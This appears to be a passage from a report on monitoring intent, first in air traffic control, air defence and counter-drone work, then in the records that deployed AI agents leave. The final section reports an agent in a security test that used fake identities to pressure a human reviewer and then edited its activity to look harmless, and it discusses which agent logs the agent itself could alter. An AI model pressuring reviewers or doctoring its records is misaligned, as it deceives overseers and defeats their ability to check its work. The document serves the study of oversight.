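A controller who sees an airliner leave its route can ask the pilot why and tell the pilot to turn back. The aircraft's next movements are further evidence of intent.

### Comparing the track with the clearance

Conformance monitoring means checking whether an aircraft is following its clearance. Reynolds and Hansman (2002), in *Conformance Monitoring Approaches in Current and Future Air Traffic Control Environments*, treat the problem like detecting a fault in a machine. A model predicts how the aircraft should be flying, and the monitor adds up how far the observations differ from the prediction:

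$$CR=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\frac{|x_{\text{observed}}-x_{\text{expected}}|}{L_x}$$

Here $n$ is the number of quantities observed, and $L_x$ is a limit that a conforming aircraft should stay within 95% of the time. Reynolds and Hansman used limits of half a nautical mile for sideways position, 5° for direction of travel and 10° for bank angle. The monitor flags the aircraft when $CR$ rises above 1. If an aircraft is 0.3 nautical miles off its route and pointing 8° away from it, its position term is 0.6 and its direction term is 1.6. The average is 1.1, so the monitor flags the aircraft while it is still well inside the position limit.

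They tested this on a simulated airliner flying at 300 knots that missed a turn. The time to detection depended on what the monitor could observe:

| Data | Seconds from the expected start of the turn to the flag |
|---|---|
| Position | 23 |
| Position and direction of travel | 8 |
| Position, direction of travel and bank angle | 4 |
| Position and the direction set as the flight controls' target | Within 1 |

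In 23 seconds the aircraft would have flown almost 2 nautical miles. Using bank angle shortened the delay but made the score noisier, which raises the risk of false alarms. The target direction is the closest thing here to an AI agent's reasoning text, because it is self-reported and shows what the aircraft is about to do. It works this well only if the monitor knows exactly when the turn should begin, but real crews and flight computers start turns a little early or late.

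Normal turns often cause false alarms in a monitor that makes no allowance for imperfect flying. *Conformance Monitoring*, a summary of work by Seah, Aligawesa and Hwang (2010) and by Mann and Hwang (2012), describes a monitor that addresses this with a separate model for each phase of flight, including turns. Each model allows for the errors that are usual in that phase. A version for aircraft on taxiways detected simulated wrong turns up to 7 seconds sooner than a monitor that used position alone, with false-alarm rates below 10%.

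Near airports, the written plan is less useful. *Trajectory Clustering and an Application to Airspace Monitoring* (2010) found that published waypoints were a poor guide to how aircraft fly there. The paper's monitor uses typical flight paths instead, and needs no statement of intent except the destination airport. It shares a weakness with the ship-monitoring systems that learn "normal" routes from past traffic, because an unusual path may be legitimate.

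### Working out what the aircraft is doing instead

A flag shows that an aircraft has left its clearance, but not why. To find the reason, Reynolds and Hansman calculate the same score against other possible routes. They simulated an aircraft that turned a minute late and compared its track with four explanations: it was following the clearance, continuing straight ahead, skipping a waypoint, or heading for the wrong waypoint because two had similar names. The monitor soon ruled out the skipped waypoint. Continuing straight ahead then fitted best, until the aircraft turned and the original clearance became the best explanation again.

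Unlike the Bayesian probabilities of candidate goals, these scores don't have to add up to 1, so every score can be bad at once if the aircraft is doing something that isn't on the list.

*Intent Inference, Confidence Assessment, and Hazard Prioritization Status Report* (Krozel, Mueller and Schleicher, 2000), written for NASA, lists 22 possible intents, such as holding a heading, flying to a waypoint, avoiding a storm or circling in a holding pattern. Each intent implies a best direction to fly from any point. The observer takes the cosine of the angle between that direction and the aircraft's actual heading, then averages it along the recent path. The score is 1 if the aircraft flew exactly in the best direction and −1 if it flew the opposite way.

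Suppose a waypoint lies due east with a storm in front of it, and the aircraft flies 30° to the left of the direct line. If passing north of the storm calls for 35° left and passing south calls for 35° right, the scores are:

- 0.996 for passing north
- 0.87 for flying direct
- 0.42 for passing south

The ranking is clear, but the cosine changes slowly at small angles, so a wrong explanation can still score 0.87. Krozel and colleagues left the cut-off score for a valid intent to be set by later experiments. They also point out that two intents can both be right, as when an aircraft flies to the next waypoint because it is following its flight plan.

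The method is designed partly to check the intentions that aircraft broadcast. A crew may change its plan without updating the flight computer, or the equipment may fail. If the broadcast intent scores badly and another scores well, the observer should trust the track over the broadcast. The check would also expose a crew that lied about its route, but only after the aircraft had begun to deviate from the route it broadcast.

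### Weighing several models of motion

Radar readings are noisy, so an observer first has to decide whether an aircraft is turning at all. The standard method is the interacting multiple model, or IMM. It runs several models of motion side by side, such as straight flight and a steady turn, and updates the probability of each after every reading:

$$\mu_j^{\text{new}}\ \propto\ \Lambda_j\sum_i p_{ij}\,\mu_i^{\text{old}}$$

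Here $\mu_j$ is the probability of model $j$, $p_{ij}$ is the chance of switching from model $i$ to model $j$ between readings, and $\Lambda_j$ is how probable the new reading is under model $j$.

Suppose an observer puts the probability that an aircraft is turning at 5%, and assumes a 5% chance of switching between straight flight and turning before each reading. The aircraft then starts to turn. If each new reading is five times as probable under turning as under straight flight, the probability of a turn rises to 34% after one reading, 74% after two and 93% after three. The observer needs two readings before a turn looks more likely than not. With a higher switching probability, the observer would detect the turn sooner but would also mistake random noise for a turn more often.

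*iMHS* (2021) notes that such filters always lag at least one reading behind a change. Its method looks back over the whole track, so it can date the change without that lag. This helps an investigator more than a controller, who has to act on the readings so far. The IMM also blends its models after each reading, which discards the order of the manoeuvres. *Intent Inference and Syntactic Tracking with GMTI Measurements* (2011) keeps the most likely sequence of manoeuvres, so an observer can recognise a pattern made up of several turns.

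According to Krozel and colleagues, a motion model alone is useful for predicting only seconds to tens of seconds ahead, while intent inference is useful for tens of seconds to minutes. *Destination-Directed Trajectory Modeling and Prediction Using Conditionally Markov Sequences* (Rezaie and Li, 2018) surveys several methods, including one by Yepes, Hwang and Rotea that combines the two. In an example where one aircraft had to avoid another, the combination predicted the path better than either part alone over every time range. Another surveyed method gives more weight to whichever motion model points closest to the next waypoint.

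Hwang and Seah (2008), in *Intent-Based Probabilistic Conflict Detection*, give an example of why inferring intent matters for safety. An aircraft turns to avoid bad weather and comes within about 2 nautical miles of another aircraft 285 seconds later. An observer who infers the reason for the turn can predict the conflict early, because the turn makes some later movements much more likely than others.

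Rezaie and Li report a much larger benefit from knowing the destination. After the first 9 steps of a simulated 100-step flight, their model's error in predicting the final position was 368 times smaller than that of a model without a destination. Much of that improvement comes from giving the model the endpoint to within some tens of metres. If an observer supplied the wrong destination, the model would predict the wrong final position with the same precision.

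The same techniques can serve a military purpose. In *Application of Intent Inference for Air Defense and Conformance Monitoring*, Foo, Ng and colleagues (2009) used one method both to check airliners against their planned routes and to judge how likely an attack aircraft was to release a weapon. In simulation, the method gave timely results for both tasks. Wrongly flagging an airliner is far more serious in air defence, where the crew may shoot it down, than in air traffic control, where the controller makes an unnecessary radio call.

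### When the broadcast position is wrong

ADS-B broadcasts usually contain a position the aircraft calculated from satellite-navigation signals such as GPS. Someone on the ground can jam those signals with radio noise, leaving the aircraft without a satellite position, or spoof them with counterfeits that give it a false one. A spoofed aircraft then broadcasts the false position even though its crew is honest. Someone can also transmit a false ADS-B message directly, making an aircraft appear where there is none. Interference is now a familiar hazard near war zones, and it can set off false terrain warnings in the cockpit because the warning system checks the ground height at the wrong place.

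Radar can independently check an aircraft's broadcast position because it measures distance and direction without using the aircraft's satellite navigation. Multilateration does the same with a network of ground receivers that record when each transmission from the aircraft arrives. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if a signal reaches one receiver 20 microseconds before another, the aircraft must be about 6 km closer to the first. A broadcast position the same distance from both receivers would therefore be false. The time difference places the aircraft somewhere on a curve, and timings from more receivers give further curves that cross at its position.

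A mismatch between radar and broadcast positions doesn't show what caused it. If many aircraft in one area lose their positions or appear to jump at the same moment, interference is much more likely than dishonest crews. If only one aircraft disagrees with radar while its neighbours agree, its equipment or crew deserves a closer look. These checks also need ground stations within range, so they are unavailable over most of the ocean.

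### Alerts that controllers don't need

Controllers' screens show a conflict alert when two aircraft seem about to come too close, and a minimum safe altitude warning when one seems about to fly too low. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 altitude warnings from 22 facilities, along with recordings of what the controllers said.

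| | Conflict alerts | Altitude warnings |
|---|---|---|
| No response, en route centres | 62% | 91% |
| No response, facilities near airports | 44% | 61% |
| Estimated share that were nuisance alerts or unnecessary | 81–87% | 87–97% |

None of the alerts without a response led to a breach of the separation rules. When controllers acted on a conflict, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. By these estimates, only 13% to 19% of conflict alerts gave controllers useful information.

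Nuisance alerts come from software that is working correctly. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025), in *Signal Design Handbook*, give the example of two aircraft that briefly point at each other while on curved approaches to parallel runways. The software measures their current motion correctly but has no information about their intent, so it assumes they will fly straight on and predicts a collision. The controller knows that both will keep turning.

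The published rates vary with the definition. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, classed 47% of 497 alerts as false. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, give 62% for the same kind of alert. Their earlier report used that figure for alerts without a response. All these figures are shares of alerts, so they bear on precision, not the false positive rate.

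Wickens and colleagues found that facilities with more false alerts had no more missed or delayed responses to true ones, and that controllers often acted before the alert. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a laboratory study, found that student pilots complied less as false alerts became more common. They also flew better, probably because they gave less attention to the alerts. Experienced controllers may be less affected by false alerts because they build their own picture of the traffic and use the alert only as a backup.

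Some facilities have turned the alerts off. IFATCA's *Deactivation of Safety Nets* (2025), a paper from the international federation of controllers' associations, describes a European approach unit that turned them off because technicians couldn't adjust the software to the unit's separation rules. A South American provider silenced an alarm that sounded like a telephone and would have rung all day.

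A less drastic option is to change the threshold. The US conflict alert near airports predicted conflicts 40 seconds ahead, and a 2018 field study suggested that 30 or 35 seconds might safely reduce nuisance alerts. The FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* describes an eight-week simulation with working controllers to test this. The threshold can't be cut much further, because IFATCA cites an estimate that a controller, pilot and aircraft together need at least 20 seconds to respond, so a 30-second warning would leave at most 10 seconds to spare.

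Better information about intent can reduce false alerts without reducing warning time. Tang (2014) tested a NASA prototype that used limited data on the intended paths of aircraft. In simulations, the prototype produced fewer than half as many alerts involving aircraft outside the controller's responsibility as the existing system did.

### A real alert among many

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. About two minutes earlier, the controller had told the helicopter crew about the airliner. The instructor pilot said the crew could see it and asked to take responsibility for staying clear. According to the NTSB (2026), the US accident investigator, radio interference had cut the word "circling" from the controller's message, so the crew missed a clue to the airliner's path.

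The conflict alert went off about half a minute before the collision. The controller noticed the helicopter was too close, asked whether its crew had the airliner in sight and told them to pass behind it. The instructor again reported seeing an aircraft, and the controller again approved the request. The NTSB concluded that the controller should have warned both crews and ordered a turn, climb or descent. The controller was busy and short of time, and asking a question took less thought than composing that warning.

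In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, Wilson (2026) calls desensitisation to conflict alerts a concern because the alerts were common at the airport and looked the same however severe the conflict was. But the controller did respond to this alert, and Wilson gives more weight to the controller's expectation that pilots would keep clear by sight, as they so often had before. The controller checked by asking the pilot, whose answer was also a self-reported signal and could be wrong without any dishonesty.

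The Durango Herald reports that the NTSB has recommended lowering the altitude at which cockpit collision-avoidance systems stop directing pilots to take evasive action, from 900 feet above the ground to 300. The agency's investigators found that this could eliminate 90% of near misses.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral Fogarty led the official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The ship's recorded data differed sharply from what its crew believed:

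| | Recorded data | Crew's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily | Descending to attack |
| Speed | Typical of an airliner | Typical of a fighter |
| Transponder | Civilian signal | Military signal as well |
| Identity | Airliner in a civil air corridor | F-14 fighter |

The Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* that the inquiry found the *Vincennes* crew had misinterpreted correct computer data. The newspaper's editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* adds that at least one other US ship nearby had the same information and read it correctly. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* names the *Sides* as one such ship and says it dismissed the aircraft as non-hostile only seconds before the *Vincennes* fired.

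In the transponder mistake, the crew discounted good evidence because of what they expected. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that an operator picked up a military signal from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both civilian and military traffic, and attributed it to the airliner taking off. The ship also detected the airliner's civilian signal, but the officer in charge of air defence gave it little weight because he knew that Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent both. A sailor then checked the flight schedule and didn't find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the timetable involved two time zones and the flight was late.

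Misreading the altitude did even more damage than losing that evidence would have. Suppose a climb is 20 times as likely from an airliner as from an attacker, and a descent is 20 times as likely from an attacker. Mistaking a climb for a descent then shifts the odds by a factor of 400. A formula for combining evidence cannot correct an error of that size in its inputs.

The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had only about seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and its destruction. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the captain never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the battle, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Because the captain was looking for proof of innocence, every failed check made the aircraft look more dangerous,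 including a search of a timetable in the dark.

### Ukraine International 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran's investigators said the crew of the mobile missile launcher had failed to realign it with north after moving it, as Janes (2020) reported. This time the radar data itself was wrong: the radar detected a real aircraft, but its direction was off by 107°, according to The National's *Iran says misaligned radar led to Ukrainian jet downing*. The airliner came from the airport to the south-east but appeared to come from the south-west.

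Canada, which lost many citizens and residents in the crash, set up its own inquiry. The Forensic Team's *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* found a similar error of 105°. It concluded that the operator had fired deliberately but had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. The crew should have noticed the misalignment during the six hours the unit had been in place. Any flight leaving the airport would have appeared off by the same angle, so comparing one airliner's known position with its position on the radar could have exposed the fault.

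The false direction also matched what the crew feared. Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq that night, its troops were expecting a counter-strike, and the target seemed to approach from the direction of Iraq. Evidence against an attack was available, because the airliner's transponder was working and its altitude and path were normal for a departure.

The launcher's crew tried to report the target within 30 seconds of detecting it, but the message never reached the coordination centre, which had cleared the flight and might have recognised the alignment error. According to World of Aviation, the unit's rules prohibited operators from firing without an order if they couldn't reach the centre. The rule was meant for this situation, though time pressure can explain the crew's hasty judgement.

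Iran's final report named the operator's actions as the primary cause. The Canadian team looked further up the chain of command. The team notes in *Command and Control Failures* that the military coordination centre had civilian radar data and flight information for the airliner, and that Iran never disclosed where the missile unit and its immediate commanders fitted into the system for sharing this information. Outside investigators could therefore establish roughly what the operator saw and believed, but not who else could have corrected the mistake.

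## Drones: telling threats from birds, hobbyists and errors

The air-defence crews who shot down the two airliners were right that an aircraft was there, but people guarding an airport or a military base against small drones often can't be sure whether they have detected an aircraft, because a small drone and a large bird can return similar radar echoes.

Counter-drone work has five steps. A sensor detects an object, and software joins successive detections into a track. Software or a person then classifies the object as a drone, a bird or something else. The defenders judge what its operator intends, then respond, for instance by closing a runway, jamming the drone's control signal or shooting it down. Each step depends on the ones before it, so if a star is mistaken for a drone, any judgement of intent is meaningless.

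### What each sensor contributes

| Sensor | Main contribution | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Position and speed, whether or not the drone transmits | Birds produce similar echoes |
| Radio receiver | Often the drone's model, sometimes the pilot's position | Needs a signal that it can recognise |
| Camera, visible-light or infrared | A picture, which may show a payload | Narrow view, so another sensor usually has to point it |
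| Microphone | The sound of the rotors | Short range, and airports are noisy |
| Remote ID receiver | Identity and position, as the drone reports them | The report may be missing or false |

How well a radar can detect a drone depends on the drone's radar cross-section, which *URANUS* (2022), a paper on tracking drones, defines as a measure of how much energy the drone reflects towards the radar. To tell drones from birds of similar size, some radars measure small frequency shifts within the echo. Spinning rotors produce a fast, regular pattern of shifts, and beating wings produce a slower one. The difference is harder to detect in a faint echo from far away.

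Many radio receivers detect drones by comparing the signals they pick up with a library of known drone signals. INTERPOL (2022) found that such systems were better at detecting drones from the most popular manufacturers, and warned that custom-built or modified drones might have given different results. A list of candidate goals has the same weakness as the library, because an auditor can't use it to recognise a goal that nobody listed.

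Combining sensors makes it easier to identify objects in the air. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the Ongoing Response to Reported Drone Sightings* (2024), a Homeland Security official described a radar that points a camera at whatever it detects so that the camera can identify it. This is especially useful if a drone has no standard radio signal.

Remote ID is the drone equivalent of the AIS broadcasts that ships send. US rules require most drones to transmit an identity number, the time, their position, altitude and speed, and the location of either the pilot's controls or the take-off point. The broadcast doesn't include a destination or purpose, so a defender can't compare the flight with a declared task.

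A drone's failure to broadcast is only weak evidence that it is hostile. When hostile drones are rare, even if only a small share of innocent drones fail to broadcast, they will far outnumber the hostile ones.

### Inferring a drone's destination

Once defenders are tracking a drone, they can try to work out where it is going. Liang, Ahmad and Godsill developed a method for this in *Joint Object Tracking and Intent Recognition* (2023) and tested it on data from Gamekeeper, a Thales radar that detects small drones up to 7.5 km away. Bridging distributions need a list of possible destinations, but this method allows the destination to be any point. It also allows the destination to change during the flight, because drones often fly through a series of waypoints.

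The model treats the destination as a hidden point $r$ that pulls the drone towards it. Along each axis, the drone's velocity $v$ changes according to

$$dv=\eta\,(r-x)\,dt-\rho\,v\,dt+\sigma\,dB$$

where $x$ is the drone's position. The first term is the pull towards the destination, the second is drag, and the third is random noise. In the version that Liang and colleagues tested on the radar data, $r$ stays fixed for a while and then jumps to a new place at a random moment.

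The observer never sees $r$ or the moments when it jumps. A particle filter therefore keeps many guesses about when the jumps happened. For each guess, a Kalman filter estimates the positions of the drone and its destination. Guesses that predict the next radar reading well gain weight, and the others lose it. The result is a probability distribution for the destination, and the threat score is the share of it that lies inside the protected zone $A$:

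$$P(r\in A\mid \text{readings})=\int_A p(r\mid\text{readings})\,dr$$

Suppose the zone begins at a long straight fence, and the best estimate of the drone's destination is 100 metres outside it, with a standard deviation of 200 metres. The score is then 31%. If further readings leave the estimate unchanged but reduce the standard deviation to 50 metres, the score falls to 2%. A moderately high score early in a flight may therefore reflect the observer's uncertainty more than the drone's behaviour.

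On 100 simulated tracks, the model with jumps had a typical error of 14 metres in locating the destination, compared with 19 metres for a simpler model whose destination drifts continuously. The real data consisted of only four tracks of one 3.5 kg quadcopter surveying a site near the port of Antwerp, plus two unidentified objects that happened to be in range. When the quadcopter left its permitted area and turned back, the model predicted its return soon after it left the previous waypoint.

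For the unidentified objects, the researchers placed an artificial protected zone near the radar. One object flew into the zone, and its score passed 50% up to 20 to 30 seconds before it entered. At 15 metres per second, a drone covers 300 to 450 metres in that time. The other object stayed out, and the method correctly gave it a low score.

These two cases can't establish a detection rate or a false positive rate. The method inferred a destination, although Liang and colleagues describe the test as revealing malicious intent. The researchers had invented the zone, so whoever was flying the first object can't have meant to violate it. A hobbyist who didn't know about a real zone would get the same score as an attacker on the same path. A drone that crosses the zone on its way to somewhere beyond it could also get a low score, since its destination lies outside.

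### False alarms at working airports

In September 2021 INTERPOL and the Norwegian police tested 17 counter-drone systems at Oslo's main airport while it stayed open. Police pilots flew ordinary shop-bought drones, and the suppliers' own trained staff operated the detection equipment. The scoring deducted three points for each false positive, so the number of false positives can be worked out from the published scores:

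| Test | Systems counted | Total time watched | False positives | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 3 | 58 minutes | 25 | 26 |
| Radio and other passive sensors | 7 | 159 minutes | 19 | 7 |
| Several sensors combined | 5 | 113 minutes | 11 | 6 |

The total time is the combined length of the test flights monitored by each system. The table leaves out one radar and two combined systems because their published penalties duplicate figures from other tables and don't match their overall scores.

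On average, each of the three radars gave a false alarm about every 2 minutes and 20 seconds. In the passive test, two systems produced all 19 false positives, and the other five produced none. The rows don't compare the technologies fairly, though, because the radar and combined tests took place in rain with a single model of drone, while the passive test took place in dry, cloudy weather with three models. A drone was flying in every test, so the figures don't show how often the systems would raise an alarm with no drone around.

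The figures also aren't false positive rates, because nobody counted the birds and other objects that the systems correctly ignored. INTERPOL doesn't say what caused the false alarms, so we don't know how many were birds.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran much larger tests, but its published summary gives no false-alarm rate. *Section 383 Update and UAS Detection System Process* (Lyons and Patterson, 2024) describes a programme with 14,772 drone flights at five airports. Of the 21 detection technologies, 62% completed the programme. In earlier trials, according to Insurance Journal (2018), the systems produced many false sightings, drone-tracking radars failed when drones hovered, and heavy radio traffic hid some drones' transmissions. The FAA advised airports not to buy the systems.

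Birds are a problem even for a good classifier because there are so many of them. In July 2021, two months before the Oslo exercise, police monitoring detected 125 drone flights around the airport, or about four a day. Suppose a radar there also tracked 5,000 birds a day and mistook 1% of them for drones. It would raise 50 false alarms a day, and only about 7% of its alarms would be for real drones.

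Those real drones would rarely be attacking. INTERPOL describes all 125 flights as illegal and inside the airport's 5 km no-fly zone, while PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports that two had approval and that dozens were too close to the airport. By either account, unauthorised flights were routine. INTERPOL adds that most drone incursions are unintentional, but that it is very hard to tell during an incident whether there is a threat. Being in a forbidden place is therefore much weaker evidence of hostility for a drone than it was for the fishing fleet in North Korean waters.

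### Thousands of witnesses in New Jersey

People can produce false alarms faster than radars can. In November 2024, residents and police in New Jersey began reporting large drones at night, some of them near military sites. The FBI opened a tip line on 3 December and had received about 5,000 tips by 14 December. An FBI official said on a White House call that fewer than 100 of them seemed worth investigating further. Investigators mapped the sightings and found that the densest areas matched the approach paths to the three big airports serving New York.

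Some of the most alarming reports had ordinary explanations. On 26 November firefighters warned off a medical helicopter because they thought they saw three drones near its landing site. Reason's *Newly Released Documents Show What the Feds Knew* describes government slides that matched the sighting to three commercial aircraft approaching a nearby airfield. The planes were flying towards the observers, so they seemed to hover in formation. According to other slides, "drones" seen over the sea were airliners making an S-shaped turn on their way to JFK airport, and a "drone" spraying grey mist was a propeller plane with condensation at its wing tips.

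Documents in The War Zone's *What Cops Saw Chasing Down New Jersey Drones* show that police officers were witnesses too. One officer reported more than 13 drones over a reservoir. In another case, police radios across a county failed for a few minutes, and an officer at headquarters noticed a drone nearby at the time. The reports also contain claims that drones could jam signals. At Trenton's airport, a controller reported drones both by sight and on radar, the fastest at 150 knots, which is ordinary for a small aeroplane but very fast for a small quadcopter.

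News reports and official appeals encouraged people to look up and told them what they might see, so one mistaken idea could lead to thousands of reports. The five thousand tips were therefore much weaker evidence than five thousand independent judgments would have been. The AIS silences near Argentina were more convincing because news coverage doesn't affect whether a receiver picks up a ship's messages.

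A few sightings remained unexplained. A military official on the White House call said trained security staff had seen drones over two bases, Picatinny Arsenal and Naval Weapons Station Earle, but nobody had found the operators or knew what they wanted. Some of the police reports are also hard to explain as planets or low-flying cargo planes, according to The War Zone. Federal agencies, in a joint statement quoted by WOKV, attributed the sightings to a mix of lawful drones, aircraft, helicopters and stars.

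Bloomberg Government's *White House Says There’s No Problem With Drones Over New Jersey* (2025) reports the next administration's statement that the drones flying in large numbers had FAA authorisation for research and other reasons, and that many belonged to hobbyists. Both administrations dismissed the idea of a threat, but their explanations imply quite different numbers of real drones.

### A motive without a confirmed drone

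On 22 September 2025, Copenhagen Airport suspended flights for hours after people saw objects in its airspace. The next day, police said that a skilled pilot had flown two or three large drones over the airport, apparently to show off (Associated Press, *Danish police investigate after drones flew over Copenhagen Airport for hours*, 2025). One senior officer described an actor with "the capabilities, the will and the tools" to do this (Dawn, *Copenhagen, Oslo airports reopen after drone sightings*). *Drone sightings close Copenhagen and Oslo airports*, a fact-check by broadcasters (EBU Spotlight), also accepted the sightings. It rated videos as showing drones near Copenhagen's airport, but found only official statements to support the sighting near Oslo's.

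Nine months later the Danish police closed their investigation without a suspect. They had described an operator's skill and motive before establishing that one existed, and they still could neither confirm nor rule out that there had been drones at Copenhagen Airport (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, 2026, *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*).

Suspicion was reasonable at the time because around two dozen drones had crossed into Poland earlier that month and Denmark was about to host a European summit. These events made a hostile drone more likely, but they couldn't establish that a particular light over the airport was one. The Danish armed forces concluded from soldiers' observations and technical information that drones had flown over military sites several times that September, which makes drones at the airport more plausible but doesn't confirm them.

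### Attacks that leave no time to judge

Defenders sometimes have almost no evidence by which to recognise a real threat. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from Ukraine, with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia and launched from lorries nearby. Defenders watching for aircraft approaching from the border had no long track to analyse. The movements of the lorries and their cargo were earlier evidence, but an observer would have had to distinguish them from ordinary freight.

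At 15 metres per second, a drone takes about five and a half minutes to reach a target 5 km away, but only 33 seconds to reach one 500 metres away. In the Oslo tests, the radars typically took about a minute from the start of a flight to detect the drone, probably in part because it had to climb into view. A drone launched from 500 metres could therefore hit its target before there was a track from which to infer its destination. An AI agent can give even less warning, because the first command that departs from its declared task may also be the one that does the damage.

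How much evidence defenders should wait for depends on the cost of being wrong. Let $p$ be the probability of an attack, $F$ the cost of responding to something harmless, and $M$ the harm that a response would prevent if the attack were real. Responding is worthwhile when $pM>(1-p)F$, which gives a threshold of

$$p>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a needless response does a hundredth of the harm that responding to a real attack could prevent, defenders should act at a probability of about 1%. If it does half as much harm, as shooting over a crowded airport might, they should act only at about 33%. Waiting usually brings better evidence, but it also reduces the harm that a response can still prevent, and defenders who wait too long may be unable to stop the attack. If a delay cuts the preventable harm, $M$, to a tenth, the 1% threshold rises to about 9%.

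When the evidence is poor, the better responses are those that do little harm and can be reversed. In Copenhagen, officials stopped flights but decided against shooting the drones down because of the passengers, planes and fuel below, the Associated Press reported. Later that week, after sightings at military sites, Denmark banned all civilian drone flights from Monday to Friday (Silk, 2025, *Denmark bans civil drones after more sightings*).

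The ban hurt lawful operators, but it kept most hobbyists on the ground, so any drone still in the air was more likely to be hostile. Similarly, moving passwords away from a coding agent's project makes a request for them more suspicious. The ban couldn't reduce false alarms from aircraft and stars, which had misled many people in New Jersey.

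## What records deployed AI agents leave, and what monitoring them has found

Someone overseeing an AI agent usually knows that it ran, but getting a complete record of what it did is difficult.

When a coding agent runs a command, the model sends a request, known as a tool call, from the provider's servers to the agent software on the user's machine. The software runs the command and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. This exchange can leave traces in five places:

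| Record | Who controls it | What it leaves out | Could the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's transcript | The company that serves the model | What happened on the machine, apart from the result sent back | Not easily, but the agent writes much of the content |
| Agent software's log | Whoever runs the agent | Anything the software doesn't report | Yes, if it can change the software or its settings |
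| Operating system's records | The machine's owner | The user's request and the model's reasons | Usually only with administrator rights |
| Network traffic | Whoever runs the network | The content, unless a proxy decrypts it | Not if the recorder is on a separate machine |
| Service's log | The website or company that the agent contacts | Everything that happened elsewhere | Not the server's log, but it can edit its own posts |

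An agent exploited the last of these in a cyber-security test by AISI in July 2026. According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, it used fake identities to pressure a human reviewer to accept its code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which would have misled anyone who later read only the visible page.

### What each record misses

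*Mind the Gap* (Holmwood, 2026) compared three of these records for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Windows. A proxy decrypted the traffic between the agent and the model, the agent software sent out its own log, and Windows recorded each program that started. Such a proxy can capture even a command that touches only local files, like the Ansible agent's search of git history, because the tool call travels over the network.

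For a simple command that wrote a line to a file, all three records agreed, but matching them took some work. The network record and the software's log share an identifier for each tool call, but Windows doesn't record it. Holmwood therefore put a marker in the text of every command, which an investigator can't do once the commands have run. Windows also logged about 900 events in a session with one tool call, excluding file reads.

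The software's log gave the size of a command's output but not the output itself. Holmwood had to switch the logging on, with separate options for the details of tool calls, their content and the user's prompts. Two companies that use the same agent may therefore hold very different logs. An auditor should find out which options were on before drawing conclusions from missing records.

A more serious problem is that the network record and the software's log both contain the command as the model wrote it, which can differ from the command that ran. In one test, the command included a variable for the computer's name. Both logs kept the variable, and only the Windows record showed the actual name. In another session, Windows recorded 27 program starts that appeared in neither log. The agent software had launched 26 of them without a request from the model, including git commands and a check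 for other editors on the machine. An overseer with only the Windows record might attribute those 26 to the model.

Holmwood also assumed an attacker with full control of the machine, and produced a case where the network record and the software's log matched but were both wrong about what had run. Holmwood concludes that an overseer needs the operating system's record too. That record alone, though, could show that an agent opened a password file but not whether the user had asked it to.

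### What the law requires, and who can demand the records

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. A national authority can obtain a provider's logs by making a reasoned request.

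These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays them until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties do not cover an ordinary coding agent unless someone puts it to a high-risk use. The Act also does not list the events that an agent's log must contain, so a company could comply without logging the output of a crucial command.

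Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, reports should include the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause, which are hard to provide without good logs.

Those logs have no settled format. Holmwood notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have built OpenTelemetry, an open standard for software records, into their coding agents. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, still count the variety of formats as an obstacle to reliable analysis. There is also no settled way for agents to identify themselves to the services they use. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has been drafting a way for bots to sign their web requests cryptographically. A website can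 then check who is behind a signed request, but an agent that doesn't sign looks like any other visitor.

MINT (2026) describes a proposed US bill that would give developers 15 days to report incidents. If the Department of Homeland Security ordered it, they would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry and submit to an audit or forensic review. Disobeying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day. One trigger is concealed behaviour that evades monitoring, so officials would often need some evidence of concealment before they could secure the records that prove it.

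Without such powers, outsiders depend on the company's consent. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress complained that Anthropic was unwilling to give them information they had requested about agents that broke into other organisations' systems. METR got wide access to records of the same incidents by signing an agreement with the company. Anthropic says the access includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides consent.

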